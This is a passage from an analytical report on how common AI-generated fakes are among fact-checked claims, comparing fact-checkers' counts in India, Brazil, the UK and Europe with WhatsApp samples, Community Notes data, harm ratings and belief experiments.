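EDMO suggests two reasons for the drop in April: a lack of major crises, and the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video-generating app. News events explain more of the pattern. In January, AI clips accompanied the American capture of Venezuela's president, protests in Iran, killings by immigration agents in Minneapolis and farmers' protests in Europe. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran was the subject of 39% of the network's fact-checks in March but only 11% in April. The June recovery coincided with a fashion for AI-generated clips of football fans, often sexualised, during the World Cup.

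Sora's closure fits less well, because the AI share recovered in June without it and only three of the 112 Full Fact articles mention a Sora watermark. People may have used Sora for more of the clips, since watermarks can be cropped out, but other tools were available to replace it.

The website ImageWhisperer's worldwide collection of fact-checked claims shows a similar dip in May. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) classes 683 of 2,189 claims (31%) from 1 January to 21 April as involving AI, and its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) does so for 94 of 379 (25%) in May. This is weak support because the number of claims in the collection fell by 56% in a single month, which suggests that ImageWhisperer had changed how it gathered them. The collection may also include articles that EDMO counts.

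### Who answers the questionnaire

The AI share in EDMO's series also depends on the total number of fact-checks. The network counted 210 AI fact-checks in both October 2025 and June 2026, but the share rose from 12% to 15% because the total fell from 1,722 to 1,361.

Some of these swings come from changes in which organisations replied. The two smallest totals in the table are for February and June 2026, and the German news agency dpa is not listed as a contributor in either month. It contributed in October to January, April, May and September, and the total in those months was never below 1,486. February was also a short month, and the Spanish agency EFE's fact-checking team did not contribute. If dpa checks fewer AI clips than the average member, its absence alone would raise the AI share. EDMO doesn't break the numbers down by organisation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

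The network also counts articles, so a clip that circulates in several countries can be counted many times. EDMO's brief for November links to articles by Spanish, Italian and Irish fact-checkers on AI-generated videos of a classroom of children in Islamic prayer. Fabricated images may spread between languages more easily than written claims, which need translating. Three of the four most widely circulated false stories in October 2025 consisted of AI images or videos of President Zelensky in platform shoes, the theft at the Louvre and the destruction caused by Hurricane Melissa. Yet only 12% of that month's articles were about AI. A few widely circulated AI fakes can therefore account for much of the AI count.

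### iVerify in Pakistan

Some fact-checkers describe a surge in AI content without giving its share of their fact-checks. iVerify Pakistan, which the Centre for Excellence in Journalism in Karachi runs with backing from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reviewed its work from December 2023 to November 2025. Dawn reported in January 2026 that iVerify Pakistan described 2025 in the review as the year when AI-led misinformation transformed Pakistan's digital landscape.

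Staff identified 1,026 suspicious claims and checked 513 of them. They found 78.2% of the checked claims false and 19.7% misleading, according to UNDP's *When Knowing What Is Real Saves Lives* (2026). Neither this account nor the Center for Excellence in Journalism's *Can Facts Survive AI?* (2026) gives the number of checked claims that involved AI. UNDP writes that AI-enabled misinformation accelerated rapidly and that people used it to create new forms of abuse against women in public life.

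iVerify reports the same direction of change as the others, but only on the basis of its staff's judgement. Even an AI share for the whole two years would be hard to compare with BOOM's, because it would combine a period when AI cases were still fairly rare with one when they were common.

### Comparing levels

| Organisation | Period | AI cases | All fact-checks | AI share | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
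| BOOM (India) | 2024 | 108 | 1,291 | 8.4% | AI-related fabrication |
| BOOM (India) | 2025 | 219 | 1,067 | 20.5% | AI-generated content |
| Lupa (Brazil) | 2024 | 39 | about 850 | 4.6% | Deepfakes and other AI-generated items |
| Lupa (Brazil) | 2025 | 159 | about 640 | 25% | The same |
| Full Fact (UK) | January 2024 to March 2025 | – | – | 8% | Confirmed or suspected AI |
| Full Fact (UK) | January 2025 to March 2026 | about 190 | about 800 | 24% | The same |
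| EDMO (EU and Norway) | October to December 2025 | 667 | 4,813 | 13.9% | Content that people created or manipulated with AI |
| EDMO (EU and Norway) | September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 15.4% | The same |
| iVerify (Pakistan) | December 2023 to November 2025 | – | 513 | – | – |

Lupa's 25% and BOOM's 20.5% don't show that AI fakes were more common in Brazil than in India, or that both countries had more of them than Europe.

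The definitions differ, and Full Fact's seems looser than BOOM's. EDMO also changed its wording, from stories "using AI-generated content" in October and November 2025 to content "created or manipulated" with AI from December. EDMO treats these as one series, so the questionnaire may not have changed. But if the new wording led some newsrooms to include retouched photos, part of December's record would be due to the change in wording.

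The kinds of claims that each organisation checks matter at least as much. Full Fact spends much of its time on politicians' use of statistics, such as whether hospital appointments rose as fast as ministers claimed. Misusing a statistic doesn't require AI, so every such article lowers the AI share. If Full Fact had published 100 fewer of them over the 15 months, its share would have been about 27% instead of 24%, with the same fakes in circulation. EDMO's contributors range from news agencies to Medizin transparent, an Austrian site that examines medical claims. A newsroom that concentrates on viral video will usually report a higher share than any of these.

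### Comparing directions

Changes over time are easier to compare, because an organisation's habits largely cancel out if they stay the same from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the odds of an AI fact-check rose by a factor of 2.8 at BOOM and about 6.9 at Lupa. They rose by a factor of about 3.6 at Full Fact, over slightly different periods. For EDMO, the factor from September 2025 to September 2026 was at least 1.3. It could be much higher, because the September 2025 share is known only to have been below October's record of 12.2%.

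The timing also matches fairly well. BOOM's share jumped in the second half of 2025, Full Fact reported its 27 cases for October, and EDMO's run of records started the same month. Newsrooms on different continents are unlikely to have changed their selection habits at the same time without an outside cause. Better, cheaper tools for making fakes are the obvious candidate, and EDMO points to the launch of several AI generators during the year.

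Smaller totals also pushed up the shares at BOOM and Lupa. In May 2025, 33 EDMO members published 1,760 fact-checks (EDMO, 2025). In May 2026, 32 members published 1,558. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed 141 certified organisations in 71 countries and describes a community that had "absorbed a difficult year". If money was short everywhere, newsrooms may have dropped slower investigations and kept checking viral clips, which would raise the AI share without any change in what people posted.

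### How independent the sources are

Five organisations that report the same trend are not five independent confirmations of it. They share platforms, tools and news.

Full Fact and BOOM both work with Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Full Fact may choose a claim because Facebook or Instagram users have flagged it and it is eligible for the programme. If users flagged more posts as AI, or Meta's software gave such posts more weight, AI cases could rise at every partner at once.

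Fact-checkers also increasingly use the same software to find claims. Full Fact reports that 29 organisations in 14 countries used its AI tools in 2025. Full Fact and Maldita, a Spanish fact-checker that contributes to EDMO's figures, are building a system to help more than 40 European organisations spot emerging false narratives. The first version covered only five languages, so it can't explain much of the rise in 2025, but the system will make future European counts less independent of each other.

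Shared detection tools are harder to rule out as an explanation. If SynthID helps newsrooms in several countries prove more cases at the same time, the rise in their counts will look like a worldwide increase in AI fakes. At Full Fact, however, SynthID revealed hidden watermarks in too few cases to explain more than a small part of a threefold increase.

Fact-checkers in different countries also cover the same events. Full Fact and EDMO's members both checked AI images of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, and both dealt with AI content about the war in Iran. False claims about who carried out the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney were among the most widespread stories in Europe that month, and iVerify checked the claim that the attackers were Pakistani. A single dramatic event can therefore raise AI counts in many countries in the same month. This affects EDMO's monthly figures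 more than annual figures, which average over many events.

Much of the content is local, though. Brazilian AI fakes mostly used the faces or voices of well-known people, mainly political leaders. Full Fact's largest genre was invented British fines and restrictions, and BOOM had 22 fact-checks on fakes of Indian military leaders. The same few viral fakes can't explain the parallel rises, because these are different clips for different audiences, and their makers probably had different motives. The overlap is greatest for slop. EDMO describes AI videos of people and animals saving babies from danger, which closely resemble the animal rescues in BOOM's slop category.

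The counts are good evidence that fact-checkers in several countries found and published more AI cases in 2025, and moderately good evidence that the cause lay outside any one newsroom. They are less useful for judging the size of BOOM's rise because none of the other organisations is Indian, so the comparison can't separate what changed in India from what changed at BOOM. A much better test would compare BOOM with a second Indian newsroom that had the same audience and covered the same elections and conflict with Pakistan, but had different staff and a fixed rule for counting AI cases.

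## Samples of what people share, and the effect of selection

To find out how common AI fakes are, researchers need a sample of messages that fact-checkers didn't choose. WhatsApp chats are encrypted, so researchers have to ask users to share their messages.

### AI content in Indian WhatsApp groups

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard collected such a sample in India and reported in *Nature* in 2024 on the AI content they found. Garimella's draft paper, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, describes the sample and the method. About 400 people in rural India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, totaling over a million items. The study concentrated on roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. The tag means that a message has passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Researchers examined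 each item by hand for signs of generative AI.

They found fewer than a dozen AI-generated items, under 0.6% of the viral messages. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic building passed off as the new railway station in Ayodhya. Others were propaganda, including a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. The rest included an erotic video and an inspirational one, both of which a fact-checker would have little reason to examine.

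The 0.6% figure is the AI-generated share of viral messages of every kind, true or false. BOOM's 20.5% is a share of fact-checks, nearly all of them about false claims, so the two percentages measure different things.

The study also relies on a convenience sample, mostly in Hindi, from a few villages. Garimella argues that anything truly viral would probably have turned up in it. That is reasonable for content that spread across the Hindi-speaking north, but a clip could go viral in Tamil or Bengali without reaching these groups. The study leaves out Facebook advertisements, which carried most of the AI health scams that BOOM checked in 2024. The researchers found no AI-written text, perhaps because they had no reliable way to recognise it. The data are from 2023, so they can't show how common AI clips became in 2025.

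### How many viral messages were false

The companion study *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) helps with the difference in denominators. It collected viral messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia. The Indian part covers one village in Jharkhand, where 31 young Hindu men donated data from 164 groups between June and August 2023. The study's software removed names and phone numbers, blurred faces and skipped groups with fewer than six members. A fact-checker from the village rated 158 of the 604 viral messages (26%) as misinformation.

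If the same proportion held in the AI study, about 520 of its 2,000 viral messages would have been false. Even if all the AI items were false, they would have made up only about 2% of the false messages. BOOM's AI share in 2023 was 8.2%. The 2% is only a rough estimate because the two samples come from different places, but it is a much fairer comparison with BOOM's share than 0.6%.

Before generative AI, old photographs were a more common form of misinformation than photoshopped ones in Indian political WhatsApp groups. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) collected 1.6 million images from more than 5,000 such public groups between October 2018 and June 2019. Three journalists labelled 2,500 of the images, and the study estimated from these labels that about 13% of all image shares were misinformation. Old images taken out of context made up roughly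 34% of the misinformation, memes with false quotes or statistics 30%, and photoshopped pictures 10%. The journalists could not classify about 42% of image shares, so the true proportion may have been higher.

### Later samples and counts

The largest follow-up, *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026), uses messages that 3,127 people donated in about 100 places in Uttar Pradesh, but it does not measure AI content. The messages date from April to September 2024, which covers the whole general election. Of more than 5.5 million messages, 55,936 (about 1%) carried the "forwarded many times" tag. Nemani and Garimella kept all of these and added a random 5% of the rest, which gave them 273,913 messages to analyse.

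This sample is a much better base for a prevalence estimate than the 2023 one. It is larger, approximates the state's mix of ages, religions and castes, and includes ordinary messages as well as viral ones. Local annotators labelled 16,379 messages for false or misleading claims, hate speech and political content, among other features, but the main labels do not include AI generation. Adding a label for it would produce an estimate for 2024. Software could not easily do all the labelling, because the models in the study did not reliably recognise misleading claims.

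The only figure for AI content during that election is less precise. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, Garimella put the AI share of the content seen at perhaps 1%. The article's main example is a video, made from old footage with basic editing tools, in which Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to say that the ruling party wanted to scrap caste quotas. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit told the World Economic Forum that it saw fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio.

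*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political uses of AI in India and Taiwan, also found few deepfakes. But it describes many other uses, such as songs and videos that glorified the prime minister and AI portrayals that candidates had authorised themselves. The AI share of all political posts is therefore a poor guide to the AI share of false ones, since a song praising a politician may be entirely synthetic and contain no claim that a fact-checker could test.

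The Quint traced at least 19 unlabelled AI visuals on public platforms during India's state election campaigns between January and April 2026. The Dutch foundation DAHRD counted 432 AI-generated posts about Assam. Both are minimum counts without a total number of posts, so neither shows what share of posts was AI-generated.

| Source | Period | Denominator | AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Eckles | October 2018 to June 2019 | All images in public political groups | Not measured |
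| Garimella and colleagues, India | June to August 2023 | 604 viral messages, true and false | Not measured |
| Garimella | August to October 2023 | About 2,000 viral messages, true and false | Fewer than 12 |
| Nemani and Garimella | April to September 2024 | All viral messages and 5% of the others | Not measured |
| The Quint | January to April 2026 | None | At least 19 |
| Chowdhury | 2025 | 1,067 fact-checks | 219 |

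None of these samples gives the AI-generated share of false posts alone, which is the figure needed for a direct comparison with BOOM's.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that turn out to be false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of 118,112 claims from 39 organisations received a true verdict. By contrast, about half of the posts that users asked Grok, an AI chatbot on X, to verify were accurate. Newsrooms choose which claims deserve an article, while Grok answers whatever users send it. Full Fact (2025) says it can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out.

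There is no single standard for deciding what to check. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes judging what is worth checking as subjective and even personal. Newsrooms also start from different material. In Shahi and Hale's data from six Indian tiplines, no user sent claims to more than one organisation, so each newsroom learned what a different group of people found suspicious.

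**Novelty** probably raises the AI share. BOOM can answer a tipline user with an article it has already published, so a familiar falsehood doesn't need a new one. Such repeats are common, and fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false messages from the Jharkhand village. A newly generated clip usually needs its own article, but so does an old video with a new false caption, so novelty reduces the count only for claims that return more or less unchanged.

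False images made up about 26% of the 2,000 most-shared images in Garimella and Eckles's study but only 13% of a random sample, so a newsroom that looks for viral posts will find more falsehoods. Fact-checkers had already checked about 27% of the false images in the popular group and 20% in the random one. The 20% figure is based on about 13 images, but it suggests that popularity was far from the only factor in what they checked.

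The Indian data don't show whether AI fakes go viral more often than other fakes, which is what matters for the AI share. In the 2024 sample, about 10% of political videos and 24% of videos about violence carried the "forwarded many times" tag, compared with 1% of all messages. Many of BOOM's AI cases and much of the mislabelled old footage were about politics or war, so looking for viral videos will turn up both.

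Expected harm should pull the AI share down if newsrooms apply it strictly. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a model for choosing claims by the damage they could do. It asks three questions in order:

- Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantially false understanding?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm?
- Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it?

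The number of believers needed to cause harm depends on the type of harm. One man who believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory carried out an armed attack on a Washington restaurant, whereas a damaging consumer boycott needs thousands of believers. The model has some exceptions for claims that can do harm without anyone believing them, such as clickbait that spreads a computer virus.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied it to Full Fact's 112 AI-related articles and found that 66 of the claims had little or no potential for a specific harm. A newsroom that used the model as a strict filter would have skipped more than half of the articles.

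BOOM's slop cases would be the most likely to be dropped. If BOOM had published none of its 78 articles on slop and everything else had stayed the same, AI would have made up 141 of 989 fact-checks, or 14.3%. That is the low end of the possible range, because some slop could be harmful and would stay, and a strict filter would also remove harmless claims unrelated to AI. The model also needs more testing. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently, and wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with outcomes.

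How easily claims can be checked could raise or lower the AI share. Synthetic clips are often harder to check than old footage, which could lower the share, since one of the questions in BOOM's newsletter is whether a claim can really be fact-checked. But the Deepfakes Analysis Unit shares its findings with 12 media organisations, and comparable help may be harder to find for a forged letter or a misleading caption.

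Platform payments give newsrooms a reason to check the kind of content that platforms carry. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. Among 85 organisations that answered a question about their dependence on the programme, 37.7% got more than half their revenue from Meta. A newsroom paid by Meta has good reason to check a viral Facebook video rather than a minister's misuse of statistics, and viral videos are more likely to involve AI. But the incentive predates the 2025 rise in AI cases, and Meta's share of revenue was falling as those cases increased.

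Staff numbers limit what fact-checkers can cover. In the same survey, 38.3% of organisations reported cutting full-time staff in 2025, up from 14.9% the year before. Fewer organisations covered every topic on the list. The proportion that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the proportion for historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. The International Fact-Checking Network doesn't know whether this came from a lack of resources or a deliberate choice. Either way, it is consistent with newsrooms dropping slower investigations and continuing to check viral clips.

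The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), published in June, found that the worldwide number of fact-checks was running about 6% below 2024. BOOM's annual total fell more, by 17%, although the end of India's election year accounts for much of that drop.

### The selection formula

A simple formula combines all these influences. Suppose that *A* false AI-generated items and *N* other false items are circulating, and that a newsroom checks a proportion *p* of the AI items and *q* of the others. It will publish *pA* fact-checks about AI and *qN* about everything else. Dividing one by the other gives:

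odds in fact-checks = r × odds in circulation

Here *A/N* is the odds in circulation, and *r* is *p/q*, the ratio of an AI item's chance of being checked to a non-AI item's. The AI share of fact-checks equals the AI share of circulating falsehoods if *r* is 1, and exceeds it if *r* is above 1.

BOOM's odds for 2025 are 219 to 848, or 0.258. If AI had made 10% of the false items in circulation, the odds in circulation would have been 1 to 9, or 0.111, and *r* would have been about 2.3. If AI had made only 1% of them, *r* would have been about 26. The table gives *r* for a range of shares. These shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true share.

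| Assumed AI share of circulating false items | r in 2024 | r in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 26 |
| 2% | 4.5 | 13 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 20.5% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A mild preference for AI cases could produce an *r* of 2.3. A claim has to come to the newsroom's attention, an editor has to choose it, and a fact-checker has to prove it false. If AI items were 1.5 times as likely as others to be noticed, 1.3 times as likely to be chosen and 1.2 times as likely to be proved false, *r* would be 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.3. An *r* of 26 would need a factor of about three at every stage, which is much harder to believe.

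A high *r* is not necessarily a fault. If AI fakes spread further or do more damage than other falsehoods, a newsroom that follows its own rules should check more of them.

The formula counts distinct false claims, so a video that a million people forward is one item, just as it usually leads to one article. It also assumes that BOOM classified its cases correctly and that all its fact-checks dealt with false claims. The second assumption has little effect on the result. If 8% of BOOM's 1,067 articles had confirmed a claim as true, the same share as in the international collection, and none of those involved AI, *r* would rise from 2.3 to 2.6.

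The WhatsApp data give a rough estimate of *r* for 2023. If 11 of about 520 false viral messages were AI-generated, the odds that a false message in circulation was AI-generated were about 0.022. BOOM's odds that year were 97 to 1,093, or 0.089, which makes *r* about 4. It would be about 8 if only half of the AI items were false, and about 2 if all were false but the researchers had missed half of them. If *r* was also between 2 and 8 in 2025, BOOM's 20.5% would mean that between 3% and 11% of circulating falsehoods were AI-generated.

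That range depends on applying a misinformation rate from one village to messages from other villages, on comparing WhatsApp with everything BOOM monitors, and on *r* staying the same for two years. It is still useful for checking extreme values of *r*. For example, an *r* of 26 in 2025 would mean that BOOM's preference for AI cases had grown severalfold since 2023.

### Could changed selection alone explain the rise?

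BOOM's odds rose by a factor of 2.83 between 2024 and 2025. If AI's share of circulating falsehoods had not changed, *r* would have had to rise by the same factor. Leaving out the election fact-checks reduces that factor only to about 2.5. Most of the rise in *r* would also have had to happen around the middle of 2025, since the odds in the second half of that year were 2.75 times those in the first half.

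Staff cuts alone could not have raised *r* this much. If BOOM had cut its checks of every kind of claim by the same proportion, *r* would have stayed the same. If it had cut only its non-AI work, *r* would have risen by a factor of about 1.4. To account for the remaining factor of about 2, BOOM would have had to check about twice as large a proportion of AI items while publishing fewer articles overall.

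There is some evidence that Indian newsrooms paid more attention to AI in 2025. Alt News wrote that Indian fact-checkers first confronted AI-generated content "head on" that year. Worldwide, 49.6% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and another 42.3% called them a moderate one. Fact-checkers who worry about deepfakes will probably look harder for them.

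Newsrooms in the same country can also make very different choices. Alt News checked 39 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, while BOOM published 219 AI fact-checks, more than five times as many. Comparing their AI shares would require Alt News's total, but the gap between the counts is a good reason not to treat either as a measure of how much AI content Indians saw.

Still, BOOM was already covering AI content before 2025. It had recorded 97 AI cases in 2023 and had announced a record number at the start of 2025. Its published criteria don't give AI content any priority. BOOM could have changed its practice mid-year without changing the written rules, but there is no published sign that it did, and the change would also have had to coincide with the increases at fact-checkers in other countries. Changed selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could well account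 for part of it.

*r* can also change without any decision by the newsroom. Suppose people shared the same number of AI fakes in both years, but the 2025 fakes were more realistic and more often showed generals discussing a war. BOOM would have had good reason to check more of them under the same rules. The AI share would then have risen because the fakes were more serious, even though they were no more common.

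Selection may also have hidden some of the growth. If the number of synthetic clips multiplies, a small newsroom can't check them all and may start ignoring the more trivial ones. If *r* had fallen by half between 2024 and 2025, the odds in circulation would have risen by a factor of 5.7, twice the factor implied by BOOM's figures.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to sample the same population in the same way more than once. They could label the 2024 messages from Uttar Pradesh for AI content and then collect a new set from the same places. More simply, BOOM could draw 400 tipline messages at random each month and record which contain false claims, and which of those involve AI, before anyone decides what to publish. If about 200 were false and 10% of those were AI-generated, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points. This would show how much of the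 AI share comes from BOOM's own choices, but it would not measure prevalence on WhatsApp as a whole, because users would still choose what to forward.

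## Reach, belief and harm

Even a perfect measure of prevalence would only count items, which differ greatly in how many people see them, how many believe them and what those people do next. Most of the evidence on reach, belief and harm comes from outside BOOM.

### AI posts with Community Notes

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated posts on X with other misleading posts. It relied on X's Community Notes, which become visible to everyone only if users with different perspectives rate them as helpful. The sample is 82,076 posts that received at least one such note between January 2023 and January 2025.

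Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemma 3, to classify whether each of the 94,343 notes referred to AI-generated content. They did not check the posts themselves for signs of AI. They counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its notes referred to AI-generated content, which gave 6,024 posts, or 7.3% of the total. BOOM's AI share in 2023 and 2024 was similar, at about 8%, but this may be a coincidence, since X users and BOOM's editors choose different things to correct.

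To check the labels, three people chose which post in each of 100 pairs seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices mostly matched Gemma's labels. This suggests that Gemma classified the notes correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the users who wrote the notes were right.

| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
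| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Low believability (Gemma's rating) | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low harmfulness (Gemma's rating) | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| High harmfulness (Gemma's rating) | about 5% | about 5% |

The AI posts also averaged 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other posts. They made up 7.3% of the sample but drew about 10% of its views. Nobody has measured the difference in views for BOOM, but one of this size would not raise the AI share much. If BOOM's 219 AI cases averaged 40% more views than its other cases, they would account for about 27% of the views, compared with 20.5% of the articles.

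Part of the AI posts' advantage comes from their content. For example, they more often included pictures or video, which people repost more than plain text. Drolsbach and colleagues used a regression to compare posts with similar topics, tone, media and authors. AI posts received about 16% more reposts than comparable posts (the coefficient was 0.148 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.148 is 1.16), 12% more views and 19% more likes. The data are observational, so something the regression left out, such as how novel or funny a post was, could explain these smaller differences.

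Reach is a poor guide to belief. In the same regression, posts that Gemma rated as moderately or highly believable received fewer likes and views than those it rated as having low believability. People can share a clip because it amuses them, and some of BOOM's slop cases, such as the drunk man petting a tiger, may have spread for that reason.

The believability ratings are the weakest part of the study. Drolsbach and colleagues write that AI misinformation is "perceived as less believable", but the ratings came from Gemma rather than from readers, and Gemma's instructions stated that users had already flagged every post as misleading. Human coders checked the ratings by comparing posts rated low with posts rated high. That is a fairly easy test, and it doesn't cover the distinction between low and medium, which matters most here. About 6% of both the AI and the non-AI posts were rated high,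 so the AI posts differed mainly in having more low ratings and fewer medium ones.

Posts with notes are also a selected sample, like BOOM's fact-checks. Someone had to notice that a post was misleading, and users who often disagree had to approve the correction. They probably agree more easily on an obvious fake of a celebrity than on a misleading claim about immigration, and a convincing fake may never get a note. Both effects would make AI posts in the sample look sillier and less believable than AI posts in general. The dataset also ends in January 2025, before most of the rise in BOOM's AI cases, and Hindi is not among its six most common languages.

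### Ratings of potential harm

Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed harm more directly. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied the harm model to Full Fact's 112 AI-related items and found that 46 (41%) had substantive potential to cause a specific harm, while 66 (59%) had little or none. Harm here means a verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, so a false belief or a brief feeling of fear or anger does not count on its own.

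Full Fact's staff applied the model's three questions as four steps and dropped the items that failed each one.

| Step | Question | Items that failed | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the item create a substantially false understanding? | 17 | 95 |
| 2 | Could acting on that understanding cause a specific harm? | 19 | 76 |
| 3 | Do enough people believe it to cause that harm? | 24 | 52 |
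| 4 | Are the believers able and motivated to act? | 6 | 46 |

An item fails the first step if its main message is true. The AI images of Nicolás Maduro in American custody failed because American forces really had detained him. (Elsewhere, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the number of such items as 18, so they seem to have classified one item inconsistently.)

The second step removes false claims that nobody could act on in a harmful way. For example, a fake picture showed Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, in a hospital bed. Sunak held a safe seat and no election was due, so people who believed the picture were unlikely to do anything harmful.

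At the third step, the raters dropped an AI video of a cruise ship dumping sewage. It had more than 1.8 million views, but it would have hurt the cruise industry only if thousands of people had believed it and changed their behaviour. The comments showed that most viewers recognised it as fake.

Many people did believe an AI video of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025. The video failed the fourth step because most of them lived outside the hurricane's path and could do little in response.

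An item that passes all four steps still qualifies only if earlier research links similar claims to similar harm. One qualifying item was a false story that the financial expert Martin Lewis had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform. The story encouraged his followers to use the platform. Others included a deepfake of a public health expert selling menopause supplements and a picture of a supposed mob of migrants with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which Elon Musk shared and which received more than 1.7 million views.

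The ratings describe potential harm, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues do not claim that it occurred. They list 78 possible consequences for the 46 items. Half would affect all or much of society, for example by gradually changing political attitudes. Only one would affect a specific person, a survivor of the Bondi Beach attack whom an AI image falsely showed applying fake blood. There was no evidence that the image had damaged the survivor's health. Many of the 78 therefore depend on repeated exposure slowly changing people's views, the effect researchers dispute most.

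The evidence that viewers believed the content is also weak. Raters judged belief partly from public comments, and people who comment are not a representative sample of viewers. A second review of the ratings should have made them more consistent, but it couldn't supply missing information about the audience.

Full Fact chooses claims partly for their potential to affect people's lives, so the proportion of harmless items among AI fakes in general is probably higher than 59%. The study didn't rate any falsehoods made without AI, so it can't show whether AI makes a claim more harmful. Full Fact announced the results in *What's the harm?* (2026), under a headline saying that fact-checking "reveals the true scale of AI fakery". That overstates the results, because Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn against generalising from claims that fact-checkers selected.

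The study provides good evidence that a large audience doesn't guarantee harm. At least 22 of the 112 items had a million or more views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. The highest recorded view count, over 11 million, was for an AI image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey. By contrast, a fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK received only about 2,000 views, but the media covered it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

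### The model applied to two BOOM cases

The pictures of Shah Rukh Khan with two American wrestlers at the Maha Kumbh pass the first step, because the meeting never happened, but they fail the second. Someone who believed them would be wrong about an actor's travels but would have no obvious reason to act on that belief. The potential for harm looks very low with the caption that BOOM checked, though a different caption, such as one accusing Khan of mocking the pilgrims, could change that.

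General Chauhan's supposed admission is harder to rate. India did lose aircraft, but the false number and the false request for a ceasefire misrepresent how the conflict went, so the clip passes the first step. It probably passes the second as well, since believing that the army had concealed a defeat could affect people's support for the government or the armed forces.

The third step can't be completed because an effect on public opinion would require many believers, and BOOM did not report how many people saw the clip or how they reacted. The fourth step depends on who believed it. Indian voters could act on a loss of confidence in their government, while Pakistani viewers who already believed in a victory might not change their behaviour. The deepfake could have been much more harmful than the Kumbh pictures, or it could have reached mainly people who already agreed with it.

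Rating all 219 cases would have the same problem. BOOM could make these ratings possible by recording view counts and a sample of replies when it checks a claim, but this would not work for private WhatsApp messages.

### Belief in AI-made news

Experiments can measure belief directly. In the largest recent one, reported in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each participant rated eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Humans wrote four of the items and AI generated the other four, and two in each group were fake. Participants did not learn which items were which until afterwards.

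The human items came from news outlets and known sources of misinformation, or repeated common false narratives. To make the AI versions, Stefkovics and Gere gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a headline and asked for a similar title, a short text and a picture. Participants rated how real each item seemed on a scale from 1 to 4, and how likely they were to share it.

| | Seemed real (1–4) | Would share (1–4) |
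|---|---|---|
| Real news | 2.60 | 1.93 |
| Fake news | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| AI-generated | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| Human-made | 2.34 | 1.84 |

Whether an item was true affected belief far more than whether a human or AI had made it. Participants judged 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones to be mostly or completely real. Fake human news scored 0.50 standard deviations below real human news, and fake AI news scored 0.43 below it. Fake AI news scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher than fake human news on belief, and 0.02 higher on willingness to share.

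Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that people would find AI items less credible. They describe the evidence for this as weak, but people in fact found the AI items slightly more credible. This difference may not mean much, because their statistical model allowed for differences between people and between countries but not between stories, and the experiment used only 24 items. A few unusually plausible stories could produce a gap of that size.

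The experiment is limited evidence about BOOM's cases because participants saw text with a still picture, not a general speaking in a cloned voice. The AI versions were based on existing headlines, so the experiment tested how well AI could rewrite and illustrate a false story, not whether it could invent a better one. The results come from European online panels and cover only one topic, and Indians who receive a clip from a relative on WhatsApp may react differently.

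Earlier experiments had mixed results. Stefkovics and Gere recount that one found people rated false tweets by GPT-3 as more accurate than those written by humans. Another found that Americans rated AI-generated fake news about COVID-19 as less accurate but shared it at a similar rate.

A meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research consortium based in Switzerland, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* reports that, in more recent studies from the meta-analysis, people rated AI-generated text higher for accuracy and credibility but had become more sceptical of false visual material, including deepfakes.

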